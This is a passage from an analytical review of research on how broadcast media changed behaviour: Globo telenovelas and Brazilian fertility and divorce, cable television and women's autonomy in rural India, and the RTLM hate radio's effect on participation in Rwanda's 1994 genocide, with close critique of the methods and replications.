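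If the novelas did lower births, the census can't show whether women came to want fewer children themselves or only stopped worrying about what the neighbours would think, because it has no questions on attitudes. Researchers later asked such questions in Indian villages with cable television.

### Could something else have lowered births?

A politician who could get his town a transmitter could probably get it a road, power lines or a clinic as well, and all of these might reduce births. So patronage doesn't guarantee a fair comparison between areas with and without Globo. The clearest cases of licences traded for votes also date from Sarney's presidency and later, when Globo had already reached more than a third of the areas.

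Comparing areas deals with this fairly well, because each census recorded how many households had electricity, piped water or a refrigerator, and how many doctors and nurses there were. With these controls, the estimate of −0.030 has a standard error of 0.0145, so it is only just significant. Adding the index of purchasing power that Globo used to assess its markets made no difference. The estimate from individual women is much more precise but controls for this less well, because the researchers knew each household's wealth and schooling only as they were in 1991 and used those values for all the earlier years. If electricity and Globo both reached a town in 1984, any fall in births caused by electricity would look like an effect of Globo.

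La Ferrara and colleagues also checked whether births in these areas were already falling faster, by graphing births from ten years before Globo's arrival to ten years after it. Births dropped only after the signal came, and stayed lower by about the same amount. This is the strongest evidence for the study's conclusion, although the regression behind the graph, as the draft describes it, adjusts for the calendar year but not for lasting differences between areas.

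They also checked whether fertility was already lower in areas that would get Globo only by the next census. The estimated difference was only 0.002 with controls, but the margin of error runs from about −0.03 to +0.04, so the test could easily have missed a difference as large as the effect they attribute to Globo. Chiu and colleagues found the same weakness in many tests of parallel trends. A check on neighbouring areas is more informative. Women had no fewer children where only the area next door had Globo, and the margin of error excludes an effect of −0.03. If regional development were the real cause, births would probably have fallen on both sides of the border. The result also suggests little spillover between areas, though there may have been plenty within them.

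Because Globo reached areas at different times, the estimates use areas that got it early as a baseline for areas that got it late, a further problem that economists had not yet recognised in 2012. In the comparison of areas, this probably made the estimate too small. The outcome there is the number of children a woman has ever had, so if Globo prevented a few births every year, its effect kept growing, and using early areas as a baseline understates a growing effect. The comparison was otherwise well placed to avoid the problem, since only four areas had Globo at the start and about 500 still lacked it in 1991. The problem is potentially more serious in the data on individual women, where more than a third of the areas had the signal almost from the beginning. But the outcome there is births per year, and if Globo's effect on those was as constant as the graph suggests, early areas make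 a reasonable baseline. La Ferrara and colleagues' replication data are public, so anyone can rerun the estimates with newer methods.

Globo probably reduced births a little. The timing is hard to explain otherwise, and the reduction occurred among the same women, and at the same ages, as the national decline. The evidence that the novelas in particular were responsible is weaker and depends mostly on the match between viewers' and heroines' ages.

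### Separation and divorce

Novelas may have made leaving a marriage look normal, as they may have done for small families. About 12% of the heroines in the 115 novelas were divorced or separated, and 26% were unfaithful to their partners. In *Television and Divorce*, Chong and La Ferrara (2009) used the same three censuses and transmitter data and found a significant increase in separation and divorce among women after Globo arrived. The increase was larger in smaller areas, where the signal reached a higher proportion of people.

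Divorce rose by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points among women aged 15 to 49, or one or two women in every thousand, according to the Inter-American Development Bank. The bank compares this to the effect of six more months of schooling, at a time when women averaged 3.2 years. Chong also reported that divorce rose by 0.1 percentage points on average when a novela's heroine was divorced or unmarried. This is a weak test of whether content mattered, because 71% of the heroines were unmarried and most seasons must have had one.

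Brazil did not allow divorce until December 1977, which complicates these findings. Before then, couples could separate legally but could not remarry. Chong and La Ferrara counted separated and divorced women together, so their 1970 figure isn't zero by definition. A change in the law that affected the whole country equally would not affect their comparison, but this one may have had more effect in the more developed places, which Globo also reached first. Divorce requires a court and a lawyer, and a wife who leaves usually needs an income, all of which were easier to find there. For the roughly 1,300 areas that got the signal during the 1970s, only one of the three censuses came before it, so nobody can use them to check whether separations there were already rising faster.

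The legal change also affects the count because a divorced woman who remarries is no longer recorded as divorced. The census share therefore depends on how soon women remarry as well as on how many marriages end. It also depends on whether women report their separations. A woman whose husband had left years before might have told the census taker in 1970 that she was married, then told the truth in 1991 because separation no longer seemed shameful. That would be a change in social norms, quite possibly one that the novelas encouraged, but it would not mean that more marriages were ending.

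## Did cable television improve women's status in rural India?

The Brazilian censuses recorded births and separations, but not opinions. In India, while cable television was spreading from village to village, interviewers visited the same women three years in a row and asked what they believed and what they were allowed to do. The economists Robert Jensen and Emily Oster used the answers in *The Power of TV* (2007), which became a standard reference on television and women. They reported that within months of cable's arrival, women were less likely to accept wife-beating, less likely to want a son and freer to make decisions at home. A revised version appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2009. The development researchers Vegard Iversen and Richard Palmer-Jones then reanalysed the data and disputed many of the study's conclusions.

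### What came with the cable

Until the early 1990s, Indian viewers had only the state broadcaster, Doordarshan, which showed mostly government news, programmes on economic development and a few serials. Then satellite channels such as Star TV arrived. In villages, a small-scale entrepreneur would typically buy a dish and a subscription and run cables to paying neighbours within about a kilometre. In the villages that got cable during the study, the share of people who watched television at least once a week rose from 40% to 80% or from 50% to 90%, depending on the year cable arrived.

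Game shows and soap operas were the most popular programmes. One of the biggest hits, *Kyunki Saas Bhi Kabhi Bahu Thi*, followed a rich industrial family in Mumbai. Women in the popular serials were better educated than village women and had fewer children, and many worked outside the home or ran businesses. Jensen and Oster suggested, in the words of NBER's *Cable Television Raises Women's Status in India*, that viewers "emulate what they perceive to be desirable behaviors and attitudes" without anyone urging them to.

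That is only a conjecture, because the interviewers did not ask which programmes people watched. Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2014) pointed out in *TV, female empowerment and demographic change in rural India* that many Indian soap operas also promote conservative family values. Jensen and Oster measured the effect of getting cable, not the effect of particular programmes.

### Three years in 180 villages

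The data came from the Survey of Aging in Rural India, which covered 2,700 households in 180 places in Bihar, Goa, Haryana, Tamil Nadu and Delhi in 2001, 2002 and 2003. This was not a random sample of rural women, because every household had a member aged 50 or over and the Delhi households were mostly urban. Interviewers spoke to all the women aged 15 or older in each household, and only 4% of the households dropped out.

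Jensen and Oster built three measures from the answers. The first was the number of situations, out of six, in which a woman thought a husband was justified in beating his wife, such as when she neglected the children or cooked badly. The second, an index of autonomy, combined questions about who decided on the woman's health care, major purchases and visits to family, whether she needed permission to go to the market or see friends, and whether she could keep money of her own. The third, son preference, was whether a woman who wanted another child wanted a boy.

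In the 2007 draft, 65 villages already had cable in 2001 and 94 still had none in 2003. In the replication, the counts are 91 and 68. The other 21 villages got cable in between, and the estimates depend on them. Jensen and Oster used difference-in-differences with a separate baseline for each woman. They got much the same results when they left out the villages that already had cable in 2001.

Entrepreneurs chose where to offer cable and preferred richer, more densely populated villages. The comparison removes fixed differences like these, but cable might also have gone to villages where incomes or attitudes were already changing. With only three surveys, Jensen and Oster could check for this only among the 11 villages that got cable between 2002 and 2003. Attitudes there had barely changed in the previous year. They also found five villages where cable arrived within three months after a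 survey, so the entrepreneur was probably already preparing to set up during the interviews. Women's answers in these villages had, if anything, become slightly less favourable. Both checks are reassuring, but they cover very few villages.

### The reported effects

The table gives the main estimates from the 2007 draft.

| Outcome | Average | Change with cable |
|---|---|---|
| Situations that justify beating (0–6) | 1.6 | −0.19 |
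| Autonomy index, in standard deviations | 0 | +0.19 |
| Wants the next child to be a boy | 55% | −12 points |
| New children and pregnancies per woman per year | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| Girls aged 6–10 in school | 75% | about +6 points |

Boys' enrolment did not rise, although the difference between boys and girls was itself only marginally significant.

Jensen and Oster wrote that these effects were in some cases as large as those of about five years of education. They based this on autonomy, which was 0.0335 standard deviations higher for each extra year of schooling among the women in the sample. Cable's effect of 0.19 standard deviations therefore equaled between five and six years of schooling, and the average woman had about three and a half. The comparison is less impressive than it sounds because schooling was only weakly associated with autonomy, so even a small effect would equal several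 years of school. The abstract of the 2009 article no longer mentions the comparison.

The fertility estimate is too large to take literally. Each woman supplied only two yearly figures for new children and pregnancies. In the ten villages that had cable by 2002, both figures came after its arrival, so the estimate depends on the other 11 villages. Newly connected villages had had cable for only six or seven months on average when the interviewers returned. In that time a woman would normally have conceived about 0.08 children, so a fall of 0.09 would mean cable had prevented more pregnancies than would have occurred without it. Births may well have fallen, but by much less. Women under 35 were no less likely to say they wanted more children, so cable may have delayed births without making families smaller. The 2009 article used a simpler measure, whether a woman was pregnant when interviewed.

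### The replication

In *All You Need is Cable TV?* (2018), Iversen and Palmer-Jones reproduced most of the results in Jensen and Oster's 2009 article exactly, using data and code that Jensen and Oster gave them. The raw survey answers no longer existed, so the replication started from the finished dataset.

They then noticed an odd result in Tamil Nadu, where about 80% of women in 2001 supposedly thought a husband could beat his wife if her parents did not provide the expected jewellery or money. In the National Family Health Survey, a large official survey with a nearly identical question, the figure was 3.1%. The interviewers had not asked the question described in the published article. A suspected dowry murder in Tamil Nadu was in the news at the time, so the survey's organisers had replaced the dowry question with one about a wife who took household money and misused it or spent it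 on herself.

Cable had reduced agreement with this item more than with most of the others, as the replicators' estimates show:

| A husband may beat his wife if | Change with cable, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| She cooks badly | −7.1 |
| She misuses household money (published as "her family does not give jewellery") | −5.4 |
| She neglects the children | −3.6 |
| She shows disrespect | −2.8 (not significant) |
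| He suspects her of being unfaithful | +1.3 (not significant) |
| She goes out without telling him | +1.6 (not significant) |

With all six items, cable reduced the number of situations in which beating was considered acceptable by 0.161. Without the money question, the reduction was 0.107 and only marginally significant. Part of that weakening is arithmetic, since the index is a sum and the money question contributed 0.054 of the reduction. The question was mislabelled, but asking whether a man may beat his wife for spending money on herself is still a reasonable way to measure tolerance of beating. Iversen and Palmer-Jones objected, though, that the wording was leading and that no other survey could confirm the answers.

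Tamil Nadu is a more serious problem for this result. Women there accepted beating in three situations on average, compared with 0.9 to 1.9 elsewhere. When Iversen and Palmer-Jones left the state out, cable had no significant effect on any of the six items or on the index. Six of the 21 villages that got cable were in Tamil Nadu, so leaving it out also removes more than a quarter of the evidence. Still, the finding that cable made Indian women less tolerant of beating may apply only to a few villages in one unusual state.

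They also tried a definition of progress from Alaka Basu and Gayatri Koolwal, who had criticised the usual survey measures of empowerment. Basu and Koolwal argued that what matters is whether a woman rejects beating in every situation. The estimated effect of cable on the share of women who did so was −0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points either way. This is compatible with the table above, because a woman could stop believing that bad cooking justified a beating but still believe that neglecting the children did. Her score on the index would then fall without reaching zero.

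The autonomy result held up better. Iversen and Palmer-Jones estimated an effect of 0.026 with a standard error of 0.006, and it stayed significant when they dropped either of two overlapping questions about visits. Women had gained most in decisions about major purchases, which Basu and Koolwal count as part of a wife's traditional responsibilities. When Iversen and Palmer-Jones kept only questions about a woman's freedom to please herself, they found an effect of cable if they used the question on whether she needed permission to visit, but not if they used the one on whether she helped decide on visits to family. These questions sound almost the same, yet 35% of the women who said they needed no permission to visit relatives also said that other people decided whether they could stay with family, so the answers are too inconsistent to support very fine distinctions.

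### Women without schooling

The replication's most important finding is that cable had much less effect on women who had never been to school, who made up 53.8% of the panel. Cable reduced the number of situations in which women considered wife-beating justified by 0.32 among those with some schooling and by 0.06 among those with none. The estimates for autonomy were 0.051 and 0.010, respectively. Most of the average effect therefore came from women with some schooling. In Brazil, by contrast, Globo's effect on births was largest among women with the least schooling.

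In their 2007 draft, Jensen and Oster had noticed larger effects among better-educated women, who they thought might be better at processing what they saw or might simply watch more. Viewing can't account for the whole difference in effects, because many unschooled women saw the programmes and didn't change their answers. In villages with cable, 83% of unschooled women with a television at home watched at least once a week, as did 38% of those without one. Perhaps a woman needs some standing in the household before she can act on what she sees, but that can't be tested with these data.

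### School enrolment

The enrolment results held up least well in replication. When Iversen and Palmer-Jones rebuilt the village figures from the records of individual children, they got different numbers and could not find out how Jensen and Oster had constructed theirs. In the rebuilt data, girls aged 6 to 10 showed no significant gain in enrolment once the replicators allowed for changes in the year before cable arrived.

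Jensen and Oster also used official school records from Tamil Nadu, in which enrolment rose with each year of cable. The replicators objected that Jensen and Oster had treated villages reporting zero enrolment as missing data. When the replicators restored those villages and kept the original controls, each year of cable was still associated with nearly 4% more children of starting age in school. When they added controls for the quality of school buildings and for English-language teaching, the figure fell to 0.1% for girls and 0.3% for boys, apparently because villages with better schools had also had cable for longer. One version of the analysis, which used a later group of children and let each district block follow its own trend, still showed gains of 4 to 5% a year, so there is some evidence that cable raised enrolment, but it is weak.

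### Jensen and Oster's reply

In their 2014 reply, Jensen and Oster defended the index of attitudes to beating. They counted 18 reasonable ways to construct it, varying how the answers were coded and combined and which questions were left out. The effect lost statistical significance in only one. The World Bank economist Berk Özler took their side in *How scientific are scientific replications?*, a post on Development Impact, and called it data mining to take the index apart and remove its strongest component.

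Özler's objection to the subgroup analysis was stronger. In the 2014 version of the replication, Iversen and Palmer-Jones split the women by schooling, television ownership, viewing, caste and age. By Özler's count, they ran 54 tests without correcting for the number of tests, so two or three should be significant by chance. He thought a fair significance threshold would be about 0.005 (dividing the usual 0.05 by 54 gives a stricter 0.0009), and none of the three-way comparisons between schooling, cable and television met it.

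This objection is weaker against the 2018 article, where the claim about schooling depends on three comparisons. The gap between schooled and unschooled women has a p-value of about 0.006 for both beating and autonomy, so it remains significant after correcting for three tests, but not for 54. The gap for son preference is not significant. The pattern was also in Jensen and Oster's own draft, so the replicators did not find it by trying one subgroup after another.

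Iversen and Palmer-Jones mostly defended their position in a 2015 rejoinder. They argued that school quality affected enrolment and was correlated with years of cable, and that villages with zero enrolment belonged in the data. They later defended splitting the index into its components, pointing out that the 2007 draft had done the same and that Basu and Koolwal gave theoretical reasons for treating the components separately.

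They also argued that the study was too small to reliably detect effects of the size it reported. In their 1,000 simulated surveys, with 21 of 180 villages gaining cable, such effects usually went undetected. The study's significant estimates are therefore probably exaggerated, as the impossible fertility figure suggests. The autonomy estimate is more than four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but some other change that reached the same 21 villages along with cable could explain it.

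The increase in reported autonomy among women with some schooling holds up. Acceptance of wife-beating probably fell in certain respects, but that result depends heavily on Tamil Nadu. The son-preference result comes only from women who wanted another child, a much smaller group, and the enrolment results are too fragile to rely on.

### New attitudes or new answers?

After six months of watching city families on television, a woman may still think a husband is entitled to hit his wife for cooking badly, but have learned not to say so to an educated interviewer. Jensen and Oster raised this possibility themselves, but replied that births and school attendance had also changed and are much harder to misreport. They also found that fertility had fallen only among women young enough to have children, so women had not simply learned to report fewer pregnancies. The replication weakened their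 argument by undermining the evidence on enrolment. The data do not record whether husbands actually hit their wives less often.

After cable arrived, women became less tolerant of wife-beating over cooking, money and children, but no less tolerant of it over infidelity or going out without permission. If they had merely learned that outsiders disapprove of wife-beating, they should have rejected it in all six situations in the survey. This is weak evidence against the simplest version of that explanation, but women may have learned which answers were respectable on some questions sooner than on others.

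Jensen and Oster also argued that even if women had only learned which answer to give, that would still be progress, because people have to know the "correct" attitude before outcomes change. This is true if the women learned what their neighbours now approve of, because the village's perceived norm would have changed. If they learned only what interviewers from the city approve of, their husbands' and mothers-in-law's expectations may be the same as before.

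Researchers can test for learned answers if they plan for it. Diva Dhar and her colleagues ran a randomised trial of a two-year programme on gender attitudes in Indian secondary schools. They measured pupils' tendency to give answers that made them look good before the programme began, and found no sign that it explained the programme's effect. Fiala, Fleisje and Reiremo reanalysed the trial, reproduced its results exactly and noted that the effects had not faded two years after the programme ended. But classroom discussion is a much more direct attempt at persuasion than a soap opera.

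### Community radio

The economist Felix Rusche published the closest later study in 2025. It covers India's community radio stations, small local broadcasters that the government began licensing widely in the 2000s to promote development. Rusche mapped the stations' coverage and used differences in reception caused by hills, which is a better basis for comparison than Jensen and Oster had. He found that women's empowerment was one of the main themes of the broadcasts. Women in areas with a signal got more education, reported more autonomy, and married and had children later.

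People are less likely to repeat a learned answer when asked about their schooling or age at marriage than when asked their opinion of wife-beating, so Rusche's results make it more believable that broadcasts can change how Indian women live. They do less to support Jensen and Oster's explanation, because community stations deliberately discussed women's lives, with local people on air, whereas cable sold entertainment that was only sometimes liberal. Ting, Ao and Lin (2014) found that television was associated with higher status for women in rural India, but they matched viewers with similar non-viewers, a method that cannot rule out unrecorded differences between the two groups.

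## Did hate radio increase the killing in Rwanda in 1994?

Between April and July 1994, soldiers, militias and ordinary civilians in Rwanda killed at least 500,000 members of the country's Tutsi minority. A popular radio station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), had spent months vilifying Tutsis and now called for their extermination. Journalists and diplomats have often described RTLM as a main cause of the genocide. The best-known estimate of its effect attributes about a tenth of participation in the genocide to the station, but critics have disputed the method.

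### RTLM and its audience

RTLM went on air in July 1993, during a civil war. The government, controlled by the Hutu majority, had been fighting the Rwandan Patriotic Front, a rebel army led by Tutsi refugees, since the rebels invaded from Uganda in October 1990. RTLM's founders belonged to Hutu Power, a coalition of extremists, and President Juvénal Habyarimana was one of the station's strongest backers. One founder, Ferdinand Nahimana, had run the agency that regulated the mass media. He wrote editorials for RTLM and gave its journalists scripts to read. The station played popular music, took listeners' calls and passed on gossip, and it soon had the largest audience in the country.

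Before the genocide, presenters on the radio station RTLM described Rwandan history as the oppression of Hutus by Tutsis, called the rebels *inyenzi* (cockroaches) and accused named civilians of helping them. On 6 April 1994 unknown attackers shot down the president's plane, and Hutu extremists seized the government. RTLM then began calling for the killing of Tutsis in general. Presenters named people to attack, sometimes said where to find them, and read out the licence plates of cars people were escaping in. They also made it clear that the government would not punish killers.

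Researchers disagree about how far RTLM's signal reached. In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott relied on specifications from Rwanda's broadcasting agency that list a 1,000-watt transmitter on Mount Muhe in the north-west and a 100-watt one in the capital, Kigali. The political scientist Scott Straus, in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, cites a technician who testified that the Mount Muhe transmitter was the weaker of the two. If so, large parts of the country could not hear RTLM. Even if the 1,000-watt transmitter was on Mount Muhe, Yanagizawa-Drott calculated that the signal reached only a tenth of the median village and that about a fifth of villages had no reception. About a third of households owned a radio, though many people listened at a neighbour's house or in a bar.

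The International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda, a United Nations court, tried Nahimana, another founder named Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, and a newspaper editor together in what became known as the media case. In 2003 it sentenced Nahimana to life in prison and Barayagwiza to 35 years. In 2007 the appeal judges ruled that the tribunal could not base guilt on acts committed before 1994, and they reduced the sentences to 30 and 32 years, according to JusticeInfo's *Three Appeals Chamber Hearings During the Week* (2007). JusticeInfo's *The Appeal Chamber Shows the Deficiencies and the Weaknesses* (2007) reported that the judges also quashed most of the guilty verdicts but let stand the finding of a causal link between RTLM's programmes and the crimes. A court can find that a broadcast led to particular murders without knowing how many fewer people would have taken part if the station had been off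 the air, which is the number Yanagizawa-Drott tried to estimate.

### Hills and prosecutions

RTLM's founders probably chose transmitter sites that would reach as many sympathetic Hutus as possible. One transmitter stood on Mount Muhe, in a region where leading Hutu Power politicians were based and relatively few Tutsis lived. The rebels' advance from the north also limited the killing there. Comparing well-covered regions with badly covered ones would therefore probably make RTLM look less harmful than it was.

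Yanagizawa-Drott instead compared villages within the same commune, an administrative district with about ten villages. He used engineering software and a digital map to predict the signal in every 90-metre square of the country, then calculated the share of each village that had reception. After he controlled for distance from the transmitter and the village's own terrain, the remaining differences in reception came mostly from hills between the transmitter and the village. These differences were not significantly related to any of the village characteristics he could check, such as population density or distance to a main road.

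To measure participation he used the records of the *gacaca* courts, local courts that the government set up after the genocide. They prosecuted about 77,000 people as organisers, leaders or members of armed groups, which he calls militia violence, and about 433,000 others for attacks he calls individual violence. Problems with matching village names left 1,065 of Rwanda's 1,513 villages in the sample. The main regression is, in simplified form,

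log(prosecutions + 1) = β × coverage + controls + commune baseline

where coverage runs from 0 to 1. For both kinds of violence together, β came out at 0.48 to 0.53. Because the outcome is a logarithm, that means a fully covered village would have 62 to 69% more people prosecuted than a village with no signal. Few villages differed that much. An increase of one standard deviation in coverage, about 23 percentage points, raised participation by 12 to 13%. The effect on militia violence was slightly larger than the effect on individual violence, which was significant only at the 10% level, but the two estimates are too imprecise to tell apart.

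Yanagizawa-Drott used Radio Rwanda, the state station, to test whether villages with good reception differed in some other way, or whether radio of any kind encouraged later prosecutions. Radio Rwanda broadcast some anti-Tutsi material but was far less extreme than RTLM. Its coverage had no significant effect on prosecutions, and including it in the analysis left RTLM's effect about the same.

### Violence in neighbouring villages

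RTLM also increased militia violence in villages that could not receive it. When the share of people with reception in villages within 10 kilometres rose by one standard deviation (18 percentage points), militia prosecutions rose by about 48%. Reception further away made no difference, and individual violence did not spread this way.

Each additional listener within 10 kilometres of a village had about a fifth of the effect of an additional listener in the village itself. The coefficient for neighbouring villages' reception is four times the one for a village's own (2.04 against 0.505), but about 20 times as many people live within 10 kilometres as in the village.

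Yanagizawa-Drott then used these estimates to calculate how many people would have been prosecuted if RTLM had never broadcast.

| Type of violence | Prosecuted | Attributed to RTLM | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Militia, from the village's own reception | | 6,000 | 7.7% |
| Militia, from reception in nearby villages | | 16,000 | 22.3% |
| All militia violence | 77,000 | 22,000 | 29.0% |
| Individual violence | 433,000 | 28,000 | 6.5% |
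| Total | 510,000 | 51,000 | 9.9% |

28,000 is 6.5% of 433,000, and the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding. For militia violence, spillovers were larger than the direct effect, but they account for only about a third of the total effect on participation. More than half of the 51,000 perpetrators come from the estimated direct effect on individual violence, which is less certain than the direct effect on militia violence.

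The spillover estimate is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval starts at 0.53, which implies an upper limit of about 3.5. Villages in the same commune share most of their neighbours, so the estimate must depend on fairly small differences in nearby reception. Errors in the predicted signal could also create an apparent spillover, because a neighbour's reception helps predict the village's own. Yanagizawa-Drott calculated that realistic errors would produce a coefficient of about 0.16, and much larger errors about 0.42, both below the confidence interval.

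### Persuasion and coordination

RTLM could have increased violence by persuading individuals. Some of its messages appealed to hatred and fear. Others told Hutus that they could kill Tutsis and take their property without punishment, and that they might be treated as traitors if they refused. This information could give listeners a reason to kill even if they did not hate Tutsis.

The station could also have helped people coordinate. Suppose a man will join an attack only if he expects twenty others to join, because a small group is in more danger and a large one is harder to punish. A private message urging him to attack might not be enough, but a broadcast is more effective because he knows the others heard it too, and they know he did. This is called common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, knows that others know it, and so on. In an earlier version of the study, Yanagizawa-Drott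 (2012) presented a formal model in which mass media can increase violence by making coordination easier, in addition to any effect of the broadcasts' content.

The militia results fit coordination better. Militia violence did not rise with coverage when only a small part of a village had reception, but rose sharply once a large part did. If each listener had decided independently, the increase should have been steadier. This threshold is uncertain, however, because only 104 of the 1,065 villages had reception in at least half their area. The spillovers also suggest that men joined because others had joined. Perpetrators interviewed by the journalist Jean Hatzfeld recalled militia reinforcements arriving from the surrounding hills and pressuring local men to take part.

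Individual violence showed no threshold and no spillovers, which fits persuasion better. RTLM also had less effect in communes with more schooling. The effect of full coverage was about half as large where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary education was six percentage points higher. Yanagizawa-Drott suggests that people who could read had access to less extreme newspapers. The effect on individual violence was weaker where Tutsis made up more of the population, perhaps because attacking them seemed riskier.

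These patterns don't clearly distinguish between the explanations. A militia leader persuaded by the radio could recruit in the next village even if no one there thought about what other listeners had heard. Ordinary civilians usually attacked in groups, so they had reasons to coordinate too.

### What perpetrators said about the radio

Straus rejects the popular belief that RTLM caused most of the violence. Writers have compared the station to a machete and implied that killers followed its orders. Straus likens this view to the hypodermic-needle theory of propaganda.

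Straus first looks at timing. Killing began immediately after the president's death in some regions and two weeks or more later in others. He tried four maps of RTLM's possible range, and none matched this pattern. Most of the killing happened in April, but many of the most inflammatory broadcasts that the tribunal cited date from 13 May onwards. Straus also searched 34 surviving transcripts for calls to kill, the word "exterminate" and similar language. He found such language less often in broadcasts from the first month than in later ones. But only four of the transcripts definitely come from that month, so the missing broadcasts could change this result.

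His second source was a survey of 210 convicted and self-confessed perpetrators, chosen at random in 15 prisons in 2002. About 85% of those who answered said the radio had not led them to take part in attacks. Nobody named radio as the most important reason for participating. Most said that officials, local leaders or groups of violent men had recruited them in person at home, in bars or at markets. Perpetrators might lie, but few blamed the radio, even though it would have been a convenient excuse.

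Neither finding contradicts an effect of around 10%. Yanagizawa-Drott estimated how many more people took part where the signal was better, not when the killing started. Villages with reception may also have heard RTLM for months before April, so the mid-May broadcasts needn't account for the whole effect. A man recruited by a militia leader who listened to RTLM would truthfully tell Straus that the radio had not influenced him, but Yanagizawa-Drott's spillover estimate would include him. The 15% who said yes may include some who would have joined anyway.

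Straus himself found that the perpetrators who said radio had incited them committed more violence and were more likely to have been leaders, but he could not tell whether RTLM had made them more violent or whether the most violent men had chosen to listen. He concluded that radio emboldened hardliners, coordinated elites and reinforced face-to-face recruitment, and he repeated this conclusion in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019). Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages whose reception differed because of hills, but all of them were in a country where the government was already organising a genocide. His results therefore can't disprove Straus's view that the broadcasts mattered only in a wider context of violence, as Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011) observed about an early draft of the study.

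### Does reception measure listening?

Gordon Danning, who worked for an American free-speech organisation, criticises the estimate more directly in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (2018). He argues that Yanagizawa-Drott measured where people could receive RTLM at home, not whether they listened. Studies in Zambia and Kenya found that men carried radios to the fields and that people listened in shops, bars and markets. Rwandan farmers often worked on slopes, where reception is better than in the valleys. One militia member listened to the radio from the roof of his shop each morning, then told his neighbours what he had heard.

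If people in villages with poor coverage often heard RTLM anyway, listening differed less between villages than reception did. This would usually make the estimated direct effect too small. It would create a false effect only if the errors in measuring exposure were related to violence for some other reason. Danning suggests they could be, because terrain may have influenced both where families settled and how accurately the software predicted their reception.

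Listening away from home matters more when interpreting spillovers. A man who walked to the next village to hear RTLM would look like someone influenced by that village's listeners. But ordinary civilians could walk there as easily as militia members, and individual violence did not spread between villages, so such trips probably don't explain the whole spillover effect.

Danning also notes that 34% of households owned radios although only about 20% of the population could receive RTLM, and takes this as a sign that the reception figures miss some listeners. This is weak evidence, because the ownership figure comes from the 1991 census, two years before RTLM existed, so those households had bought their radios to hear other stations.

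His main statistical test measures whether reception helps predict violence in villages not used to fit the model. He repeatedly fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's regression to three-quarters of the villages and used it to rank the rest. Given two villages, the model correctly picked the one with more prosecutions 64.4% of the time with RTLM reception included and 64.5% of the time without it. For militia violence, both figures were 63.7%. For individual violence, leaving out reception lowered the figure from 64.1% to 63.5%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

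A modest effect could easily produce this result. Differences between communes account for 72% of the variation in reception, so villages in the same commune typically differ by about 12 percentage points of coverage. By Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate, a difference that size changes participation by about 6%, which would rarely change which of two villages had more prosecutions. Danning's test shows that a village's reception barely helps predict how many of its people took part, but it doesn't rule out an effect.

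He also cites the sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm, who compared whole communes and found no significant relation between RTLM coverage and killing. Comparing communes leaves out the differences between neighbouring villages that Yanagizawa-Drott relied on, and keeps the regional differences that he considered misleading. Her result is still some evidence against the large spillovers, because effects that extend 10 kilometres should partly show up between communes. She had earlier found that violence began sooner in communes with better coverage.

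Danning grants that an effect of 10% is modest and may be consistent with the interviews. He and Straus mostly object to claims of certainty or of massive effects.

### Prosecutions and deaths

The number of people prosecuted is an imperfect measure of how many took part, and a worse measure of how many died. Where killers left few survivors, fewer witnesses could accuse them, so the records may understate violence in the worst-hit villages. If RTLM increased the killing there, the estimate of its effect would be too low. Prosecutions could also reflect local quarrels or the diligence of local officials, but this would bias the result only if those factors varied with RTLM's reception.

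The courts' categories only roughly match the labels "militia" and "individual". According to Danning, the first category also included government officials and people accused of rape. The courts also prosecuted people where the crime took place, not where they lived, so a militia member who heard RTLM at home and killed someone in the next village counted as a perpetrator in that village. Some of the spillover may therefore come from existing militias travelling rather than new men joining.

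Yanagizawa-Drott checked the court records against a 1999–2000 survey of births and deaths in about 2,400 households. More of the respondents' children had died in villages with better RTLM reception. The difference appeared only among households that had lived in the same village during the genocide, and mainly among sons, whom the killers were more likely to target. The survey missed families in which nobody survived and didn't separate murders from other deaths. But because it was independent of the courts, its agreement with their records is good evidence that RTLM increased killing and not only prosecutions.

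He also estimates that RTLM caused about 50,000 Tutsi deaths, but this assumes that deaths were proportional to prosecutions, which he calls speculative. Militia members probably killed far more people each than ordinary civilians did. Since RTLM had its largest effect on militias, it could account for a larger share of the deaths than of the perpetrators.

### A broadcaster with an army behind it

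RTLM probably increased participation in the genocide, though the figure of 51,000 is much less certain than it looks. According to the same estimate, about nine-tenths of the participation would have happened without the station. Officials and militias recruited people in villages with and without reception, so comparing those villages measures only what radio added to that recruitment.

The comparison also misses any effect RTLM had on the country as a whole. If the broadcasts helped hardliners defeat moderates in Kigali, as Straus thinks, they would have increased killing in every village, including those without a signal. The total effect could then exceed 10%. Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations peacekeepers, asked other countries to jam the station. American officials decided against it, citing free speech and Rwanda's sovereignty, and the Department of Defense put the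 cost at about $4 million. Jamming might have saved many lives, but we can't tell how many from the 10% estimate, because it also includes the effect of broadcasts made before the killing began.

Much of RTLM's influence also depended on the government's power. Soldiers and militias killed thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide, so a listener who heard that refusing to take part was dangerous had good reason to believe it. The station might have persuaded far fewer people without armed men to carry out its threats and a government that let killers keep what they stole. Its audience had few alternatives, because the state station was largely inactive in the first weeks.

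The Rwandan estimate is a poor guide to how broadcasts change social norms in peacetime. It relies on court records, which show who took part but not why. Some perpetrators may have come to believe that killing Tutsis was right, while others thought their neighbours now expected it, feared the militias or wanted land. Those who acted from fear could stop as soon as the rebels won in July, without any change in their beliefs. Researchers who later tested reconciliation radio in Rwanda could ask listeners directly about their beliefs and perceived norms. Coordination can matter in peacetime too. For example, a couple may find it easier to have fewer children if they know that their neighbours watch the same serial. But the couple risks gossip rather than violence, so the size of RTLM's effect can't be carried over to a choice like theirs.

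## Did radio help reconciliation in Rwanda, and did it change beliefs or only perceived norms?

In 2004, ten years after the genocide, survivors, returned refugees and accused killers were living side by side in Rwandan villages, and few trusted one another. That year the non-governmental organisation LaBenevolencija began broadcasting a radio soap opera, *Musekeweya* (New Dawn), to encourage reconciliation. Researchers could randomly choose which communities would listen to it together, which was impossible with RTLM, and could ask listeners what they believed.

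### The drama and the experiment

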